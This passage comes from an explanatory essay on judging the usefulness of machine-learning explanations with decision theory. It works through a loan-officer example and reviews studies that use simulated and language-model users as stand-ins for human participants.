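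- The payoff is what each action is worth in each state. A right approval earns 500 euros, a wrong one loses 1,000, and letting a decline stand earns 0.
- The prior is the chance of each state before she looks at the case, here 10% for an error.
- The signals are everything she can see or already knows about the case, including the application, the model's recommendation and the explanation.

The researcher also has to know how often each combination of signals and state occurs, and usually estimates this from past cases.

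Two numbers then mark the range of sensible results:

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

R_X = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x]]

Here u is the payoff, a the action, s the state and x the information about the case. For R₀, the officer has to pick one action for all cases. For R_X, she picks the best action for each case after studying it.

Approving all 100 applications would lose the bank 85,000 euros, so the best single action is to let every decline stand, and R₀ is 0. If she studies each case, she should approve it only when 500p exceeds 1,000(1 − p), where p is the chance that the decline was an error. This means p must be above two thirds. If her information lets her identify all ten errors, R_X is 5,000 euros.

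### Three values of an explanation

The theoretical value is R_X − R₀, or 5,000 euros for the 100 loans. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is small, even perfect use of the case information would barely improve on a fixed rule, and the researcher should test explanations on a different task.

The complementary value is the part that people don't already achieve by themselves. It equals R_X − R_H, where R_H is the best payoff for an ideal reasoner who sees only the person's unaided decisions. If an officer lets every decline stand, R_H is 0 and the complementary value is the full 5,000 euros. A colleague who phones all declined applicants about their addresses might catch nine of the ten errors unaided, so an explanation could add at most 500 euros to his results.

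The behavioural value of an explanation is the average payoff with it minus the average payoff without it. Measuring this takes an experiment, preferably one that assigns explanations at random.

With the four largest of the five loan contributions, the officer doesn't see the address and lets every decline stand. With all five, the result depends on how she reacts to it:

| What happens | Errors caught | Wrong approvals | Payoff in euros |
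|---|---|---|---|
| Four features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five features, careful officer | 8 | 2 | +2,000 |
| Five features, hasty officer | 8 | 5 | −1,000 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 0 | +5,000 |

The careful officer achieves 40% of what is possible. The hasty one would do better without the fifth feature, because she catches eight errors but makes more than four wrong approvals, the point at which she breaks even. Both officers read the same five features, so any sparsity metric gives them the same score. A feature count doesn't include how often clerks get an address wrong, what a bad loan costs, or how many genuine moves an officer will mistake for errors.

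Guo and colleagues recommend checking the three values in this order. The first requires only data, the second requires a sample of unaided decisions, and only the third requires a trial of the explanation.

A trial also has to tell participants how their decisions will be scored. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, warns that researchers often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse the results with another. An officer who thinks only accuracy matters should approve any case with a better than even chance of an error. If the researcher then scores her in euros, some of her losses will come from misunderstanding the goal, but the researcher will attribute them to the explanation.

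### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's output has no value for an ideal reasoner who already has both. The proof uses David Blackwell's theorem that a signal that is only a processed version of another can't support better decisions than the original. An attribution is a processed version of the features and the output, so someone who knows how the features of every possible case relate to the true state could have worked out anything the attribution implies.

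By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from the recommendation either. Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people don't make full use of the information they have.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways people fall short. Some have an imperfect grasp of the facts, like a loan officer who skims forty fields and misses the address. An explanation helps her by pointing to it. Others have the facts but choose badly, perhaps because they are in a hurry, and an explanation can help them judge whether to trust the recommendation.

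Both kinds of people need some knowledge of their own to compare with the explanation. Someone who knows nothing about lending would benefit only if the explanation directly gave the probability that the recommendation is right. Researchers often don't count such probabilities as explanations, which Hullman calls ironic in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*

The officer's own knowledge also complicates the ceiling. The application shows only that the applicant moved recently, but she knows that he has lived in the same flat for nine years. An ideal reasoner with only the bank's records might have to let every decline stand and earn 0, because earning the 5,000 euros depends on what she knows.

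Guo and colleagues suggest using people's unaided decisions as a rough summary of what they know when a researcher can't list that knowledge. This would fail at the bank because the officer approved nobody when she saw four features. Her decisions give no information about what she knows, so a researcher would conclude that there was nothing to gain. It would be safer to have a few officers check every field of some old applications before estimating the ceiling.

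### Results from the framework

In one example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease is worth 1, an unnecessary one is worth 0, and not ordering one is worth 0.5. Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays, and substituted heart problems inferred from blood tests for the disease.

The theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, so explanations had some room to help. The complementary value was also about 0.12, so the doctors' decisions must have added almost nothing to knowing how common the disease was. But Guo and colleagues derived these decisions from radiology reports with a fixed rule, rather than using real biopsy decisions, and the rule may have imitated doctors poorly.

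They also calculated how much an ideal reasoner could achieve with the explanation alone. A similar past case was more informative than LIME or SHAP attributions, but all fell far short of the full 0.12. A doctor would have to get most of the improvement from the X-ray and the records, and the explanation could at best direct her attention. No doctors tested the explanations, so their behavioural value is unknown.

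The estimates also depend on how the researchers group cases. Every X-ray is unique, so a program that memorised past cases would seem to predict the disease perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar cases and checked that the groups worked on cases held back for testing.

For decision support, they reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The intervals for real and random highlighting overlap, which means much of the benefit may have come from something other than the information in the highlights.

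In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four types of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. On their own, the explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted the disappointing result. That is plausible, but they already knew the result. A fair test would be to predict the result of an experiment in advance.

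Their third test was the language-model audit in which the best possible result stopped improving after three internal features. The auditor saw a prompt, the model's reply and descriptions of the model's one to five most important internal features, and had to decide whether the model had learned from toxic comments. With three features, an ideal reasoner could get about 96% of the theoretical value from the descriptions alone.

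Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the auditor instead of people, and the same model had written the descriptions. One or two internal features didn't improve its accuracy, while three, four and five improved it by 2, 3 and 4 points. A researcher who looked only at the information in the list would have stopped at three, although the simulated auditor kept improving up to five. Results with human auditors might differ from both.

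The proof about ideal reasoners may not cover audits like this one, because it assumes that the explanation follows from the input and output alone. Two models' internal activity can differ even on the same text, so an ideal reasoner trying to identify which model produced a reply could learn something new from that activity.

### Trained models as simulated users

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers first test explanations on simulated users. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a machine learning model for each type of explanation. Each model learned from examples that paired what a participant would see, such as an application and its attribution, with the correct answer to the participant's question. Its accuracy on new cases measured how much the explanation revealed about the answer.

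Chen and colleagues tested simulated users on three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting a flaw in the training data. Where the simulated users did much better with one explanation than another, people did too. They warn against treating simulated accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy and against relying on small differences.

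*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared simulated users with the analysts in the second fraud study. The simulated results generally matched the analysts' results, which showed no significant difference between the three explanation methods. This agreement is weak support for using simulated users, because both tests had limited statistical power and could easily have missed a real difference.

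This kind of simulation measures roughly what an ideal reasoner could do with the information. Guo and colleagues object that an explanation containing little information can still be valuable if it leads people to use what they already know. The address is an example. A simulated user trained on the bank's records would have no data on the nine years in the same flat, so the fifth feature might not improve its decisions.

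In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave their simulated users some human limits. Each user was a decision tree with at most two levels, which learned from ten examples and rounded its numbers. One version added up only the two largest attributions, to imitate someone with little time.

They gave these users attributions optimised to be sparse, to stay the same for similar inputs, both, or neither, and made each kind as faithful as possible within those limits. They then repeated the most promising tests with 156 people, about ten per condition, whose task was to treat imaginary aliens. Of the 17 differences between explanations that the simulation had predicted, seven were statistically significant among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half of each group. None was significant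 in the opposite direction.

The clearest result came from a task where people checked whether a decision had relied on a forbidden feature. They did best with the most faithful attributions. The forbidden feature often had only a small weight, and sparse attributions tended to leave it out.

The simulation also predicted that sparse attributions would be best for people who had to predict an output under time pressure. Across all participants, sparse attributions made no significant difference, but the better-performing half did better with them than with the more faithful ones. This fits the idea that hurried readers need shorter lists, at least once they have worked out how to use them.

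The figure of 13 out of 17 is too favorable because selecting the better half removes many people whom the explanation failed to help. A bank can't ignore the weaker half of its officers. The researchers also chose some test questions because the simulated users had answered them correctly only with the explanation expected to be best. Seven out of 17 is more realistic for a workplace, although an experiment with ten people per condition could have missed real differences.

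### Language models as simulated users

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five human studies with 14 image-capable language models as the participants. They compared only how the explanations ranked, because they expected the models' scores to differ from people's.

They compare the models to badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if they are off by a similar amount in both. Suppose people are right 60% of the time with one explanation and 70% with another. A language model that scores 15 points higher than people with both explanations will rank them correctly. If it scores 15 points higher with the first but matches people with the second, it will get 75% and 70% and reverse the order. A correct ranking is guaranteed only if the model's errors differ by less than the gap between people's results.

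In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals used three types of explanation to improve a medical model. Twelve of the 14 language models tended towards the human ranking, but only five had a 95% interval entirely above zero. With three explanations to rank, a random order would match the human ranking exactly one time in six. Kenny and colleagues recommend their method as a supplement to user studies.

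Other work supports this caution. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research in which the correlation between people's and language models' survey answers varied widely. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test simulatability at scale and treats the results as an approximation that can justify later human studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) points out that simulations can miss the cognitive biases that affect people's decisions.

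One such problem is that people can accept a recommendation without reading the explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues thought had happened in their food experiment. A simulated user processes everything it receives, so simulations are most useful for discarding explanations that do badly even with a perfectly attentive reader. They are poorly suited to choosing between an explanation with four features and one with five, because the difference in how well people do with each may be smaller than the simulation's error.

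### A workflow for one named use

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose a workflow that starts from a specific use. They illustrate it with a data scientist who suspects that an image model uses the player to recognise tennis rackets.

1. The researcher and the data scientist define the problem. "Debugging" is too broad, so they narrow it to whether the model relies on an object that usually appears with the target.
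2. They select methods that might answer this question, after checking that a simpler tool can't.
3. They evaluate the methods, first with a faithfulness score and then on the task itself.

In the last step, the team creates some datasets in which two objects usually appear together and others in which they don't, so it knows which models have learned the fault. A program checks whether the explanations give more weight to the wrong object in the faulty models. Data scientists then use the explanations to identify the faulty models.

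Finally, the team checks whether the faithfulness score predicted the data scientists' success. If it did, other teams with the same problem can use the score to rule out bad set-ups before running an expensive study.

The tennis example is hypothetical and the paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence that the workflow predicts what helps real users. It is still good advice, because a team that follows it has to run the comparison that would show whether a proxy is bad.

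### What if nobody agrees on the payoffs?

Payoffs are often uncertain, as in the second fraud study, where they were guesses, but a decision may not depend on their exact values. Suppose that showing the fifth feature leads the officer to catch eight errors but wrongly approve two other applications. The feature is then worth showing as long as a wrong approval costs less than 2,000 euros, so managers who disagree about whether the cost is 800 or 1,500 can still agree to show it. With five wrong approvals, the limit falls to 800, and they would have to resolve their disagreement about the cost first.

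For an ideal reasoner facing a yes-or-no decision, the payoffs matter only because they set a threshold, the probability at which she switches from one action to the other. For the loans, the threshold was two thirds. Guo and colleagues show how to repeat the calculation for different thresholds. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is at least as good whatever the payoffs are.

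They also propose taking the worst case over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The worst-case gain is then always zero, because someone who would approve a loan at any probability can't gain from information. So the bank has to choose a plausible range of thresholds first. Costs between 500 and 2,000 euros correspond to thresholds between one half and four fifths.

It also matters whose payoffs count. The hasty officer loses the bank 1,000 euros, but eight applicants get loans they should have had. If the bank valued each of these loans at an extra 300 euros, the same decisions would total +1,400 euros instead of −1,000.

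Kenny and colleagues measure the usefulness of advice to applicants by multiplying the share of applicants who follow it by the benefit to those who do. Advice worth 3,000 euros that one applicant in ten follows has an average value of 300 euros, while advice worth 1,000 euros that half of them follow has an average value of 500. Either could be a counterfactual with a single change, so sparsity would not distinguish them.

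### Explanations as a form of respect

A commenter under Hullman's blog post objects that explanations also show respect for the people a decision affects. In one example, a model rejects a loan applicant because being trans makes their job less secure. An officer who learns this might approve the loan on principle, even if that is a worse decision by the bank's own measure. The commenter thinks it could still be right to provide the explanation. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem leaves out something important.

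Any payoff calculation has a serious limit, because an applicant's claim to know why a bank refused him remains even if few applicants appeal successfully. The bank can still measure whether its notices make an appeal possible, for example by giving people mock notices based on a wrong entry and counting how many find the mistake. That would show how well a notice serves this purpose, but the decision to offer notices would rest on other grounds.

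Another commenter points out that a radiologist who is responsible for her decisions may refuse to use an unexplained model. An explanation could be valuable because it persuades her to use an accurate model, even if the explanation doesn't improve any decision she makes with the model. An experiment that gives every participant the model's output would miss this benefit.

### How large would a trial have to be?

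With the careful officer's results, a declined application brings in 500 euros 8% of the time, loses 1,000 euros 2% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The average gain is 20 euros per application, with a standard deviation of about 199 euros. Over 100 applications, the 95% interval for the total gain runs from about −1,900 to +5,900 euros, so a trial of that size probably couldn't show that the fifth feature helped.

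About 780 applications would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. At three minutes each, they would take 39 hours. The bank could use old applications whose addresses it has since checked, so no real applicant would be at risk. The test would need several officers, because the result depends on whether they react like the careful officer or the hasty one.

Whether the trial is worth running depends on the number of such declines. At 50 a year, the careful officer's gain is 1,000 euros, which may not cover the cost of the trial. At 50,000 a year, the bank could gain a million euros or lose half a million, which is too much to risk on a guess from a feature count.

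### When a proxy is enough

A proxy is enough when a wrong choice would do little harm or someone would soon notice it. Debugging often meets this condition. A developer can pick the attribution method with the best faithfulness score and check each lead against the data, so a false lead wastes an hour of her time. The same score wouldn't justify declaring the model free of faults, because nobody would check for faults the method missed.

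A proxy is also enough when it measures the requirement itself. A credit notice has to give the lender's actual reasons, so if a reliable test shows that a list of reasons doesn't match the model, the lender can reject the list without asking anyone to read it. Passing the test doesn't make the notice useful to the applicant.

Choosing between explanations that all meet the basic requirements requires a proxy that has been validated on the same task. The readers, the decision and the time available should be similar to those in the experiment, and the scores should stay within the range tested there. Suppose a trial with lists of three to six features finds that officers earn the most with five. The bank can then use five as its standard for similar applications and screen new explanation methods at that length. The trial doesn't support using one feature or twenty, because it didn't test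 lists of those lengths.

The validation also stops applying when the task changes. If better data entry reduced the address errors from ten in 100 to two, an officer who caught both errors but still made two wrong approvals would lose the bank 1,000 euros. Five features would no longer be the right number for her, even though the explanations would look the same and have the same sparsity scores.
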